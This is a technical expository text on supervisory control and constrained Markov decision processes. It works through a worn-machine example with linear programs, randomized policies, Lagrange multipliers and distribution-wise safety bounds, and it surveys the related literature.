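So far the supervisor has known every event that occurs. Suppose that repairs never fail but the machine has no wear sensor, so the supervisor cannot tell "fine" from "wear" after a run. It must then disable "run" after every run, because the machine might be worn. With "run" disabled, the next event reveals which state the machine was in, because only "slow" is possible if it is normal and only "repair" if it is worn. After either event the machine is normal and may run again. Each cycle lasts two steps, the first earning 10 and the second earning 4 or 0 with equal probability, so the average reward is 6 per step, about 0.67 less than with the sensor.

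The general condition is *observability*. A closed behaviour K is observable if, whenever two strings in K look the same to the supervisor, any event possible after both either keeps both within K or takes both outside it. Ramadge and Wonham give the theorem that, for a nonempty closed K, a supervisor that relies only on what it observes can produce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable.

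Unlike controllability, observability is not closed under union. Consider a press with a guard that a worker may open. The supervisor can lock the guard and block the start button, but it has no sensor on the guard. Starting the press with the guard open is forbidden, and once the press starts, nothing else happens. The supervisor can safely either keep the guard locked and allow the start, or leave the guard unlocked and block the start. Allowing everything either option allows would mean leaving the guard unlocked and allowing the start only while the guard is closed, but the supervisor can't detect when it is closed. So there are two maximal solutions and no greatest one, and someone has to decide whether opening the guard or starting the press matters more.

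A common way round this is to require normality, which is a stronger condition than observability. A closed behaviour K is *normal* if the supervisor can always tell from the observed events alone whether the plant is still inside K. Unlike observability, normality is preserved under unions, so there is always a greatest behaviour that is both controllable and normal, although it may be empty. This behaviour can be very restrictive. For the press, it lets the worker open the guard but never lets the press start. A normal solution can't lock the guard, because that would mean disabling an event that the supervisor can't observe.

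Normal solutions can still be useful. Ramadge and Wonham consider two vehicles that travel one way along a track with four sections and must never share a section. One of the moves between sections is unobservable. The greatest normal solution makes the second vehicle wait at the station until the first reaches section 4. The second may then go as far as section 3, and enter section 4 once the first has reached its destination.

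### How long the computation takes

If the plant has m states and the automaton for the requirement has n, their combination has at most mn states. Every round of the procedure except the last removes at least one state, so there are at most about mn rounds. Ramadge and Wonham give a total time that grows as m²n² for a fixed set of events. Checking whether a given behaviour is controllable takes only time proportional to mn. Finding a supervisor with the fewest possible states is NP-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Partial observation also makes several problems hard in this sense, but a polynomial-time test can still determine whether a supervisor can produce a given behaviour.

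The main difficulty is that m can be very large. A plant made of 20 independent machines with three states each has 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. One remedy is to design a separate supervisor for each requirement and let an event happen only if all of them enable it. Ramadge and Wonham do this for a small factory in which two machines fill a buffer and a third empties it. A few small supervisors, such as one that counts the free places in the buffer, together have exactly the same effect as a single supervisor for all the requirements, which has 96 states and 302 transitions.

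Separate supervisors can block one another even if each is nonblocking on its own. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) shows that checking for this is much harder than checking a single automaton. If each event in a single automaton leads to only one next state, the check takes time proportional to the automaton's size. For several automata, no efficient algorithm is known, and one probably doesn't exist. The problem is NP-complete even when the automata share only one event. This is a worst-case result, and Masopust also cites work by Malik in which standard computers coped well with several practical systems of 100 million states.

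Plants with a special structure are easier to test. According to Ramadge and Wonham, it can be decided in polynomial time whether a supervisor can prevent more than k components from being in critical states at once, if the components share no events and the supervisor only coordinates them. This no longer holds when the components share one event. Komenda and Masopust (2023) show in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* that local normal supervisors together achieve the greatest normal behaviour of the whole system if every event shared between components is observable. They apply their results to the patient table of an MRI scanner.

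### When to leave probabilities out

The theorem and the procedure ignore probabilities, so their results for the machine depend only on whether a repair can fail. If one repair in a billion failed, "run then repair" would do harm about once in three billion steps, or about once in 5,700 years at one step per minute. The procedure would still remove the worn state and cut the reward from 6.67 to 4.

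Ruling out harm entirely is especially useful when nobody knows the probabilities, when they drift as the plant ages, or when an opponent chooses what happens, because the guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities. For the machine, "always slow" remains harmless however often repairs fail. Exclusion also suits plants that run without end, and harms that come from the order of events, which a suitable supervisor can often prevent completely with little loss. Examples of such harms are the two vehicles on the track and a language-model agent that sends out a file before anyone has approved it. Researchers have applied supervisors built from Petri nets (diagrams in which moving tokens represent the state) to problems like the second.

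The test is usually too strict for physical breakdowns. Almost any component can fail, so a complete model may leave the supervisor with nothing useful to allow. Engineers then leave the rarest events out of the model. This is often reasonable, but it is a judgement about probability that the result doesn't show. If the engineer leaves out failed repairs, the procedure certifies that a supervisor which permits "run then repair" excludes harm, although the true risk over 1,000 steps is 28%. Anyone given a guarantee of exclusion should therefore ask which events the model omits and how likely they are.

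Some harms can also be excluded entirely and the rest handled with probabilities. Pantelic (2011), in *Probabilistic Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems*, first restricts the plant to the greatest controllable behaviour and considers probabilities only within it. The machine's owner could do something similar by forbidding harm from running a worn machine and treating harm from a failed repair as a cost. The supervisor would then disable "run" in the worn state, and a numerical limit would apply to the repairs.

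## Computing a policy under a limit on expected harm

Once the owner sets a limit on expected harm, say an average of 0.001 per step, the task is to find the policy that earns the most reward within it. There are infinitely many candidates, since a policy can choose actions at random and base them on past events. If the engineer knows the transition probabilities of a constrained MDP, they can find the best policy by solving a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems exactly.

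### The occupation measure

The reduction describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, a list of numbers x(s, a), one for each state s and each action a available there. Each number is the long-run fraction of steps at which the plant is in s and the controller takes a. Under "run then repair", an average cycle of 3.001 steps contains 2 steps of running in the normal state, 1 repair and 0.001 idle steps, so the fractions are 0.6664, 0.3332 and 0.0003. The machine never goes slow or runs while worn, so the fractions for those actions are 0.

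The average reward is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, and the average harm is the same sum with the harm c(s, a) in place of the reward. Two policies with the same occupation measure are therefore interchangeable under a limit on average harm, even if they behave differently at particular moments. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, extend the description by occupation measures from finite models to some with infinitely many states. They also show that, under some regularity conditions, the averages are determined by how often the controller uses each action relative to the others in the same state.

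### The linear program

Some lists of fractions don't belong to any policy. The machine can't spend half its time under repair, for example, because it must wear between repairs. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, give the standard program, which chooses numbers x(s, a) ≥ 0 to

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- *cost*: Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, with one such line for each kind of harm
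- *flow*: Σ_a x(s, a) = Σ x(s′, b) P(s | s′, b) for every state s, where the sum on the right covers all pairs (s′, b)
- *normalisation*: Σ x(s, a) = 1.

The flow constraint requires the share of steps the plant spends in a state to equal the share of steps that lead into it. Singh and colleagues' example is a battery-powered radio transmitter that must minimize its power use while keeping its average packet queue below a limit.

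For the machine, c is the probability that the action does harm, which is 0.05 for running while worn and 0.001 for a repair. With d = 0.001, the constraints are:

- 0.05 x(worn, run) + 0.001 x(worn, repair) ≤ 0.001
- 0.5 x(normal, run) = 0.05 x(worn, run) + x(worn, repair)
- x(harmed) = 0.05 x(worn, run) + 0.001 x(worn, repair)
- all five numbers add up to 1.

The flow equation for the normal state follows from the others. The program maximises 10 x(normal, run) + 4 x(normal, slow) + 10 x(worn, run), and its solution is:

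| State and action | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| normal, run | 0.6575 |
| normal, slow | 0 |
| worn, run | 0.0134 |
| worn, repair | 0.3281 |
| harmed | 0.0010 |

Dividing each number by the total for its state turns the solution into a policy. The worn state has a total of 0.3415, so the controller runs a worn machine with probability 0.0134/0.3415, or about 0.039, and otherwise repairs it. It always runs a machine in the normal state. The average reward is 10 × (0.6575 + 0.0134), or about 6.71 per step.

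"Run then repair" earns 6.66. The optimal policy earns 0.7% more but causes three times the harm, because the limit allows it. An optimal policy will usually reach the limit, even if the owner set it generously and expected the controller to stay well below it.

If a state's total is zero, the division is impossible, and Singh and colleagues let a pre-specified rule choose the action. For example, with the limit at zero, the solution goes slow at every step and never visits the worn state in the long run. If the supplier then delivers a machine that is already worn, and the rule for unvisited states is "run", the machine will run until it does harm, and the long-run average will still be zero.

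### Why the best policy tosses a coin

A linear program that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of independent equations plus the number of inequalities that hold with equality. If the policy visits n states in the long run, the flow and normalisation constraints on those states amount to n independent equations, and k limits on harm add at most k more. Each of those states has at least one positive unknown, so at most k are left over for additional choices. The machine has three states and one limit, and its solution has four positive unknowns.

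*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that under K limits on average cost, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994), which credits the original result to Ross, extends it to models with countably many states. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, for the models it covers, the optimum is a mixture of at most r + 1 deterministic policies, where r is the number of independent limits that the solution reaches exactly. The machine's optimum mixes two policies, "run then repair" with a weight of 98.5% and "always run" with a weight of 1.5%.

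One way to carry out such a mixture is to run with probability 0.039 whenever the machine is worn. For a single limit, the paper on randomized and past-dependent policies shows that a round-robin policy, which needs a counter but no randomness, is also optimal. For example, running on every 26th worn step and repairing on the other 25 gives a harm rate of 0.00098 and a reward of about 6.708. Alternating suitably between cycles of 25 and 26 worn steps uses up the rest of the limit.

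The owner could also hold a single lottery on the first day to choose permanently between "always run", with probability 0.015, and "run then repair". The lottery has the same expected average reward and harm as the coin, so both satisfy the same limits on expected average harm. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of any harm is about 63% with the coin but only about 29% with the lottery, because the lottery concentrates the harm in a few very bad runs.

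Some owners will want a policy that uses neither randomness nor memory. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that randomness makes it harder to explain a system's decisions or hold anyone accountable for them. But it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state meets a set of limits. The blog post proves this with a map of N towns, where each action follows a road to another town. The controller earns 1 whenever it leaves home, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. Its total reward equals 1/(1 − γ^N) exactly when it returns home every N steps, which means that it visits every town once per tour. An upper and a lower limit on the total reward can force it to equal that value. A fast way to decide whether a suitable deterministic policy exists would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which nobody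 knows a fast algorithm.

### The price of harm

Another approach is to drop the limit and charge a penalty λ for each harm, which leaves an ordinary MDP. The penalty that corresponds to the limit is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For the machine, the best policy depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty per harm | Best policy | Harm per step |
|---|---|---|
| below 67.2 | always run | 0.043 |
| between 67.2 and 7,996 | run then repair | 0.00033 |
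| above 7,996 | always slow | 0 |

No penalty makes a policy with a harm rate of 0.001 the only optimal one. At a penalty of about 67.2, "always run" and "run then repair" earn the same after penalties, and so does every mixture of them, including the one that is optimal under the limit. A program that maximises reward minus penalties could return any of these policies, and the worst has a harm rate more than 43 times the limit. The blog post therefore rejects the idea that the right penalty turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. The constrained problem may need a random policy, even though the penalised problem always has a deterministic solution.

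The multiplier is still useful for weighing harm against reward. Allowing one more harm per million steps would raise the total reward over those steps by 67.2. If a spill does the owner damage equivalent to 500 units of reward, a limit of 0.001 is too loose, and tightening it to 0.00033 would leave the owner better off. Below 0.00033, the only way to reduce harm further is to slow the machine down, and each harm avoided then lowers the total reward by 7,996.

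The multiplier can also be used to check that a policy is optimal. For any penalty λ, the best average reward after penalties, plus λ × d, is an upper bound on the average reward of every policy within the limit, because such a policy's penalties come to at most λ × d. With a penalty of 67.2, the bound for the machine is 6.642 + 0.067 = 6.709, which is exactly the average reward of the linear program's policy. *Strong duality* is the theorem that some penalty always makes this bound equal to the best average reward achievable within the limit. A reviewer can therefore confirm the optimum by solving one ordinary MDP.

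Algorithms that search for the multiplier need an upper bound on it. The same inequality gives one if some policy's expected harm is strictly below the limit. λ is then at most the reward that policy gives up divided by the gap between its expected harm and the limit. "Always slow" gives up 2.709 and is 0.001 below the limit, so λ is at most 2,709. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) derives strong duality and a bound on the multiplier for discounted problems in which some policy is strictly below the limit.

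### What the solution proves

The linear program is exact for a finite model that is *unichain*, meaning that under every stationary policy the plant can end up for good in only one set of states. The machine is unichain because it always returns to normal. Every solution of the constraints then comes from a policy, and no policy, even one with memory, can do better in the long run than the program's optimum. If the program has no solution, no policy meets the limit.

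Suppose the machine can't go slow and the owner sets a limit of 0.0003. The program then has no solution, because the least harmful remaining policy, "run then repair", has an expected average harm of 0.00033. The method is therefore complete for limits on expected average harm, just as the classical supervisory procedure is complete for exclusion. However, it returns one best policy rather than a maximally permissive supervisor.

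*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that linear programming solves average-reward MDPs in polynomial time when all the numbers are rational, and a limit on expected harm adds only one linear constraint. In practice, the number of states and actions is the obstacle, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends linear programming only for problems of moderate size. When there are countably infinitely many states, the program has infinitely many unknowns, and *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* replaces it with finite approximations.

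Discounted problems have a similar program, in which x(s, a) gives early visits more weight. The blog post proves that every policy, even one that uses memory, has the same discounted occupation measure as some stationary policy. But all the limits must use the same discount factor. The post cites a theorem by Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard when the discount factors differ.

The best discounted policy also depends on the probabilities of the starting states. The post's example has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right subtracts 1 from the total, staying on the right adds 1, and the expected total must not be negative. If the process always starts on the left, the controller must never move. If it starts on the left three times out of four, the controller can move from left to right with probability one third, because the expected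 gain from starting on the right offsets the expected loss from moving.

The machine's optimal policy has the same weakness. It meets its limit of 0.001 exactly, and yet:

- When the coin selects "run" for a worn machine, the risk at that step is 5%.
- At step 2, the probability of harm is 0.5 × (0.039 × 0.05 + 0.961 × 0.001), or about 0.00146.
- Over 1,000 steps, some harm occurs with probability of about 63%.

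The program found the exact optimum, so a faster computer or a better solver would not change these figures. They follow from the owner's choice to limit an average, and only a different requirement can improve them.

### The probability of staying safe for ever

Linear programs can also handle some requirements about the whole run. In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) study runs that stop when the plant reaches a target, and they limit the probability that it enters a forbidden state first. They calculate this probability by multiplying the expected number of visits to each state before the run stops by the probability of entering a forbidden state from there in one step, then adding up the results. This sum has the same form as an ordinary expected cost, and they prove that strong duality holds for the resulting problem.

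*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) handles infinite runs. It changes the model so that the plant can never leave an unsafe state, and gives a reward of 1 for every safe step. A run that stays safe forever then has an average reward of 1. A run that reaches an unsafe state has an average reward of 0, because it has only finitely many safe steps. The expected average reward is therefore the probability of staying safe forever.

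The best achievable probability g(s) from each state comes from another linear program, which minimises the sum of all g(s) subject to two constraints for every state and action:

- g(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)
- g(s) + h(s) ≥ 1 if s is safe, or 0 if not, plus Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

The constraint that involves only g means no action can raise the chance of lasting safety on average. The other constraint links g to the rewards, with h accounting for temporary differences between states. For the machine, g is 1 in the normal state, where it can go slow forever. In the worn state, where the machine must survive one repair, g is 0.999, and in the harmed state g is 0. If the machine can't go slow, g is 0 in every state.

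Omidi and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum that must stay within 0.3 radians of upright despite random disturbances. They divided its positions and speeds into a grid of 201 × 201 states. Lowering the required probability from 100% towards 40% almost doubled the number of acceptable starting states. The same change made little difference for a mass moving along a line. The linear program's running time grew much more slowly with the number of states than that of another method based on discounting.

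The follow-up paper, *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026), shows how discounting can distort the pendulum's safe set. With strong discounting, the rival method accepts states from which every policy has some chance of failure. But the linear program's "100% safe" applies only to the finite model, whose transition probabilities both papers estimate from 100 simulated disturbances for each state and action. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 is missing from such a sample about 90% of the time, so a state counted as perfectly safe may still carry a risk of that size.

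The 2025 method computes the safest policy without considering other goals. The follow-up maximises the probability of reaching a goal while limiting the probability of ever doing harm, and here stationary policies can fail badly. In one version of its three-state example, the controller can wait or try for the goal. Each try reaches the goal with probability 0.08, does harm with probability 0.02, and otherwise changes nothing. A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability keeps trying until it reaches the goal or does harm, so it does harm with probability 0.2. If the limit is 0.16, the only stationary policy allowed is to wait for ever, which never reaches the goal.

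Choosing at random once, at the start, solves the problem. With probability 0.8 the controller tries until the run is decided, and otherwise it waits forever. The probability of harm is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of reaching the goal is 0.64. The model is not unichain, because the plant can end up in the goal, in harm or waiting, depending on the policy. For such models, Omidi and colleagues add unknowns to the linear program to track how the plant gets from its starting state to its final one. The solution gives two stationary policies and a rule for switching once, at random, from one to the other. They prove that the program has a solution exactly when some policy meets the limit, and that the combined policy is then optimal.

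Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove strong duality over stationary policies for a class of models wider than unichain, but leave it unclear whether it holds in general. It fails in the three-state example, where the lowest upper bound that any penalty gives is 0.64, at a penalty of 4, while the best stationary policy within the limit scores 0. Reaching the optimum requires a policy that changes over time, but the policy doesn't need to remember the lottery. Omidi and colleagues show that a policy based only on the current state and the time achieves the same probabilities.

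Omidi and colleagues also simulate a ship that must reach a port past an island in gusty wind and may anchor for good in shallow water:

| Required probability of safety | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits island or leaves the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

At the safety levels tested, the switching policy's chance of reaching port was up to 16% higher, in relative terms, than that of a stationary policy built from the same solution. However, once the lottery has been drawn, the risk of harm can exceed the limit. In the three-state example, a passenger whose controller has drawn "try" faces a 20% risk, although the limit is 16%.

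### Deleting actions before solving

To enforce a hard limit on each action, the engineer can remove the dangerous actions from the model before running the linear program. The blog post's definition of a constrained MDP already includes a list of the actions available in each state, so a shorter list simply gives a smaller constrained MDP. For a limit on the one-step risk of every action, the procedure is:

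1. Delete every action whose probability of harm exceeds the limit.
2. Delete every state that has no action left, and every action that can lead to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes, and solve the linear program for what remains.

If the starting state is removed, no policy meets the hard limit. Otherwise, the result is the best policy that meets both the hard limit and the limit on the average. The reasoning is the same as for the classical supervisory procedure.

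A hard limit of 0.002 rules out only "run" in the worn state. The linear program then returns "run then repair", which lowers the reward by 0.7%, from 6.71 to 6.66. It also reduces the worst one-step risk from 5% to 0.1% and the risk over 1,000 steps from 63% to 28%. A hard limit of 0.0005 also rules out repairs, so only "slow" remains and the reward falls to 4.

If the one-step limit applies before the controller randomly picks an action, deleting actions is stricter than necessary. The engineer can instead add one constraint per state to the program: Σ_a x(s, a) × (c(s, a) − 0.002) ≤ 0. The policy must also respect the limit in any state where Σ_a x(s, a) = 0. For the machine, the controller can then run on up to 2.04% of worn steps, which earns about 6.69.

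For exclusion, the engineer keeps only the states where g(s) = 1 and the actions that are certain to keep the system in those states. For the machine, this leaves only the action "slow" in the normal state, which is the same answer the classical procedure gave without using probabilities.

The 2025 survey of constrained MDPs also describes a safety filter, a kind of shield that enforces a minimum distance. Deleting the dangerous actions beforehand lets the linear program find a policy that accounts for their absence. A filter added to a finished policy blocks the same actions, but the policy may repeatedly steer the plant into situations where the filter has to intervene.

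## Limiting the probability of each state at each time

The policy that earns the most under a long-run limit of 0.001 has a probability of harm of 0.00146 at step 2. A time-wise bound of 0.001 therefore rules it out for a new machine. Control engineers came to time-wise bounds by way of supervisory control, where a list of forbidden states amounts to a vector with a 0 for each forbidden state and a 1 for every other state. Arapostathis, Kumar and Tangirala (2003), in *Controlled Markov chains with safety upper bound*, allow any number from 0 to 1 in this vector and treat it as an upper limit on the probability of being in that state. The requirement is

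x(t) ≤ d for every t.

Here x(t) is the *distribution* at time t, the list of every state's probability, and d gives a limit for each state. For the machine, d is (1, 1, 0.001), which restricts only the harmed state.

Each machine moves at random, but the distribution does not. Suppose the controller always runs a normal machine and runs a worn one with probability q. If n, w and h are the current probabilities of *normal*, *worn* and *harmed*, the next ones are:

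- n′ = 0.5n + 0.999(1 − q)w + h
- w′ = 0.5n + 0.95qw
- h′ = (0.001 + 0.049q)w

A new machine has n = 1. After one step w is 0.5, its highest value for small q, so the limit on harm at step 2 is 0.5 × (0.001 + 0.049q) ≤ 0.001. The largest constant q that satisfies this limit is 1/49, or about 0.0204, and the machine then earns about 6.69 per step.

### Which starting distributions stay safe

A set of distributions is *invariant* under a policy if every distribution that starts in the set stays in it. Assuming that the controller always sees the state, Arapostathis, Kumar and Tangirala identify the set of policies that keep every safe distribution safe. For a given policy, they also identify the *maximal invariant set*, which contains all starting distributions from which the policy stays within the limits forever. This set is a greatest fixed point, like the greatest safe behaviour in supervisory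 control.

*Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* computes this set by adding conditions on the starting distribution. The first condition is that x(0) is within the limits, the second that x(1) is, and so on. The computation stops when the next condition follows from the earlier ones. A linear program checks whether each new inequality can be built from the old ones using non-negative weights.

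With q = 0.0204, for example, the first condition is h ≤ 0.001. The second is 0.002w ≤ 0.001, which means w ≤ 0.5. The third would require w to be at most 0.5 after one more step. But w′ is at most 0.5(1 − w) + 0.02w, which never exceeds 0.5, so the third condition adds nothing and the computation stops. The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Probability of running when worn | Starting distributions that stay safe | Long-run reward |
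|---|---|---|
| 0 ("run then repair") | all with h ≤ 0.001 | 6.66 |
| 0.0204 | all with h ≤ 0.001 and w ≤ 0.5 | 6.69 |
| 0.039 (long-run optimum) | only n = 0.6575, w = 0.3415, h = 0.001 | 6.71 |
| 1 ("always run") | none | 9.57 |

The long-run optimum is safe at every time only if the fleet starts with exactly its long-run shares of normal, worn and harmed machines, and no fleet is bought in that condition.

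The paper proves that the computation stops if the chain is *ergodic* (it approaches the same long-run distribution wherever it starts) and that distribution is strictly inside the limits. If the engineer stops it early, after t rounds, the result guarantees safety only for the next t steps. *State-feedback control of Markov chains with safety bounds* (2003) adds lower limits, which an operator might use to keep enough vehicles in each area. It also covers many chains that cycle forever or split into separate parts, and gives an upper bound on the number of rounds. *Exact Computation of Maximal Invariant Sets for Safe Markov Chains* starts the computation from a smaller set, based on where the chain ends up in the long run.

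No such procedure is likely to work for every chain. *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that deciding whether a given starting distribution stays safe is as hard as the Skolem problem, even when there are no actions to choose. That problem asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can always answer it. The paper shows that, for MDPs, it is decidable whether some starting distribution is safe and whether all of them are. Requiring the long-run distribution to be strictly inside the limits avoids the difficult case in which the distribution approaches a limit and may or may not cross it. But optimal policies tend to end up exactly on their limits, as the machine's does.

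### Policies that change over time

*On non-stationary policies and maximal invariant safe sets of controlled Markov chains* (2004) points out that a policy that changes over time can help when the state distribution must stay within limits. The paper shows that it is enough to consider policies derived from stationary policies of a larger chain, and it gives an algorithm for finding the largest set of starting distributions that some policy can keep within those limits.

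For the machine, a constant q wastes some of the permitted risk. Only at step 2 does the probability of harm reach 0.001, and in the long run it is about 0.0007. A controller can use the rest by choosing q afresh at each step so that h′ is exactly 0.001:

q = (0.001/w − 0.001)/0.049, or 1 if this is greater than 1.

For a new machine, this gives 0.020 at the second step, 0.058 at the third, then 0.033 and 0.043, and settles at about 0.039. The average reward therefore approaches 6.71. No policy can do better, because any policy that keeps the probability within 0.001 at each time also keeps it within 0.001 in the long run, and 6.71 is the optimum under that long-run bound. So the stricter requirement does not reduce the long-run average reward if the policy may change over time, and the loss of 0.02 came from keeping q constant.

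The rule depends on both the machine's state and the current distribution. The controller can calculate the distribution in advance, so it needs only a clock and a table. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (2025) notes that policies that base their moves on the current distribution are sufficient for this kind of safety. *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy without access to the distribution can need infinite memory and random choices, even in simple MDPs.

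Because the exact problem is so hard, Akshay and colleagues search for a policy together with a certificate of its safety. The certificate is an invariant set, described by linear inequalities, that contains the starting distribution and lies within the limits. For the machine with q = 0.0204, the set "w ≤ 0.5 and h ≤ 0.001" is such a certificate, and a reviewer can check it in two lines without repeating the search. The search's memory use grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though its running time may grow faster. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear limits and describes it as sound but possibly incomplete.

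### Making the design problem convex

A design problem is *convex* if mixing two permitted solutions always gives another permitted solution, which makes the best one much easier to find. In *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015) look for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, subject to x(t) ≤ d at every step. The controller may not exceed these limits to gain reward. The limits make the problem non-convex. The state distribution x(t) is the product of all the earlier transition matrices and the starting distribution, and each matrix depends on the policy at its own step, so the limits contain products of the unknown policies.

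El Chamie and Açıkmeşe replace the limits with a stricter condition: the policy at each step must take *every* safe distribution to another safe one. The policy at one step then no longer depends on the policies before it, and the products disappear. The condition still covers infinitely many distributions, but an earlier theorem by Açıkmeşe, Demir and Harris turns it into finitely many linear inequalities. Their method then works backwards from the last step:

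1. Take the final rewards as the value of each state.
2. One step earlier, use a linear program to choose the permitted policy whose expected future reward is highest for the worst safe distribution.
3. Calculate the value of each state under that policy, and repeat step 2 until the first step.

The theorem guarantees that the resulting policy meets every limit and that its expected total reward is at least a floor, which the method computes. It doesn't bound how much less the policy earns than the best policy within the limits. An owner can get a rough bound on this loss by subtracting the floor from the best reward possible without any limits. For the machine, that difference is 9.57 − 6.66, or 2.91 per step in the long run, although the true loss is only about 0.05.

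The loss arises because the safe distributions include one in which the machine is certain to be worn. From there, only repairing the machine with probability 1 keeps the probability of harm at the next step at 0.001, so the method must set q to 0. The engineer can exclude this distribution by adding the limit w ≤ 0.5, which a new machine always satisfies under these policies. The method can then raise q to 0.0204, which makes the policy less cautious.

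El Chamie and Açıkmeşe test the method on a swarm of vehicles that explores a grid of nine cells. Cell 4 gives the highest reward but may hold at most half of the swarm, and cell 5 may hold at most 5%. All the vehicles start in cell 6. The best policy without limits sends 80% of them through cell 5 at once and then gathers the whole swarm in cell 4. The new policy keeps every cell within its limit. When several policies solved the linear program, choosing the one most similar to the best policy without limits brought the reward noticeably closer to that policy's reward.

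In this example, the probabilities represent shares of a large swarm, which is valid only if the vehicles make their random choices independently. If they all followed the same coin toss, a probability of 0.5 for cell 4 could mean that the whole swarm is there half the time.

*Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions* (2016) also requires the swarm to stay within the limits whenever it starts within them, and further requires it to settle into a chosen final distribution. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* instead designs a chain that settles quickly into a distribution strictly inside the limits, then computes the starting distributions from which the chain never violates them.

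When the starting distribution is known and the number of steps is fixed, the original problem can be solved without the stricter condition. *Safety Constraints In Control Systems* (Janak, 2025) takes as unknowns the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each time. The limits and the rules for how the distribution moves are both linear in these unknowns, so the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Solving it gives the exact optimum, and if it has no solution, no policy meets the limits. For the machine, the program has five unknowns per step, or 5,000 for a run of 1,000 steps. The stricter condition is still useful when the starting distribution is unknown, because El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's policy stays within the limits from every starting distribution that meets them.

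*On optimal control of Markov chains with safety constraint* (2006) gives a linear program for finding a stationary policy that has the best long-run average reward and is safe from suitable starting distributions. The program allows any linear limits on the state probabilities, such as a limit on the combined probability of two states. If the policy is ergodic, a separate computation then finds the suitable starting distributions.

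### Forbidden states and maximum entropy

*Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints*, by Arvelo and Martins, also uses convex optimisation, but for states that must have probability zero. Their example is surveillance, where the plant should keep returning to as many states as possible without ever entering a forbidden one. The unknowns are the long-run shares of steps, as in the linear program for expected cost, and the share of every forbidden state must be zero. Within these constraints, the program maximises the *entropy* of the shares, −Σ x ln x, which measures how widely they are spread.

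Maximising entropy lets a single optimisation find every usable state. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a share increases from zero, so the solution gives a positive share to every state and action that any permitted policy could keep using. In an example with eight states, where state 4 is forbidden, the program keeps states 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. State 6 is excluded because both of its actions can lead to state 4. State 5 is safe, but no policy can keep returning to it without risking state 4. A plant that starts in one of these five states and follows the solution has zero probability of entering state 4.

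For the machine, the program again allows only "slow" in the normal state. Because it rules out the other actions entirely, it also protects each individual history. Arvelo and Martins can add limits above zero, for instance on how often the controller uses a costly action. But such a limit is guaranteed at every time only if the plant starts in its long-run distribution. For other starting distributions, they prove that the limit holds only as time goes to infinity, and only if the safe states form a single group that does not cycle.

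### A machine known to be worn

Once someone sees that the machine is worn, a time-wise limit of 0.001 guarantees only that the risk at the next step is at most 0.001/w, where w is the probability, before the observation, that the machine was worn. With the constant q of 0.0204, a worn machine has a risk of 0.002 at every step, which is twice the limit.

The policy that changes over time distributes risk less evenly. It uses the whole allowance of 0.001/w, so each worn machine has a higher risk when fewer machines are worn. At the third step, w is about 0.26 and each worn machine has a risk of 0.0039. If only 2% of the fleet were worn, the rule would run all the worn machines at a risk of 5% each, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The fleet would have the usual number of accidents, but anyone next to a worn machine would face a risk fifty times the limit.

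The owner can prevent this by applying the limit again after each inspection. If an inspection shows that the machine is worn, the distribution is (0, 1, 0), and a limit of 0.001 then requires a repair. Applying the time-wise bound after every possible history makes it a one-step bound, and the best policy is "run then repair". El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's stricter condition has the same effect here because it covers the distribution (0, 1, 0). Adding the limit w ≤ 0.5 removes that protection, and a worn machine's risk can again be 0.002.

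## Controlling the probabilities of events with a random supervisor

In a Markov decision process the controller picks the action, but in practice someone else often does. Suppose an operator decides whether to run or repair the worn machine, and the control system can only block a button. Left alone, the operator runs the worn machine 80% of the time. The owner wants that to happen at only 3.9% of the steps in the worn state, the best rate under a long-run limit of 0.001. At each step, a classical supervisor can either leave "run" available, which gives a probability of 80%, or block it, which gives 0%. A supervisor that leaves "run" available with probability 0.049, and otherwise blocks it, gives a probability of 0.049 × 0.8, or about 3.9%.

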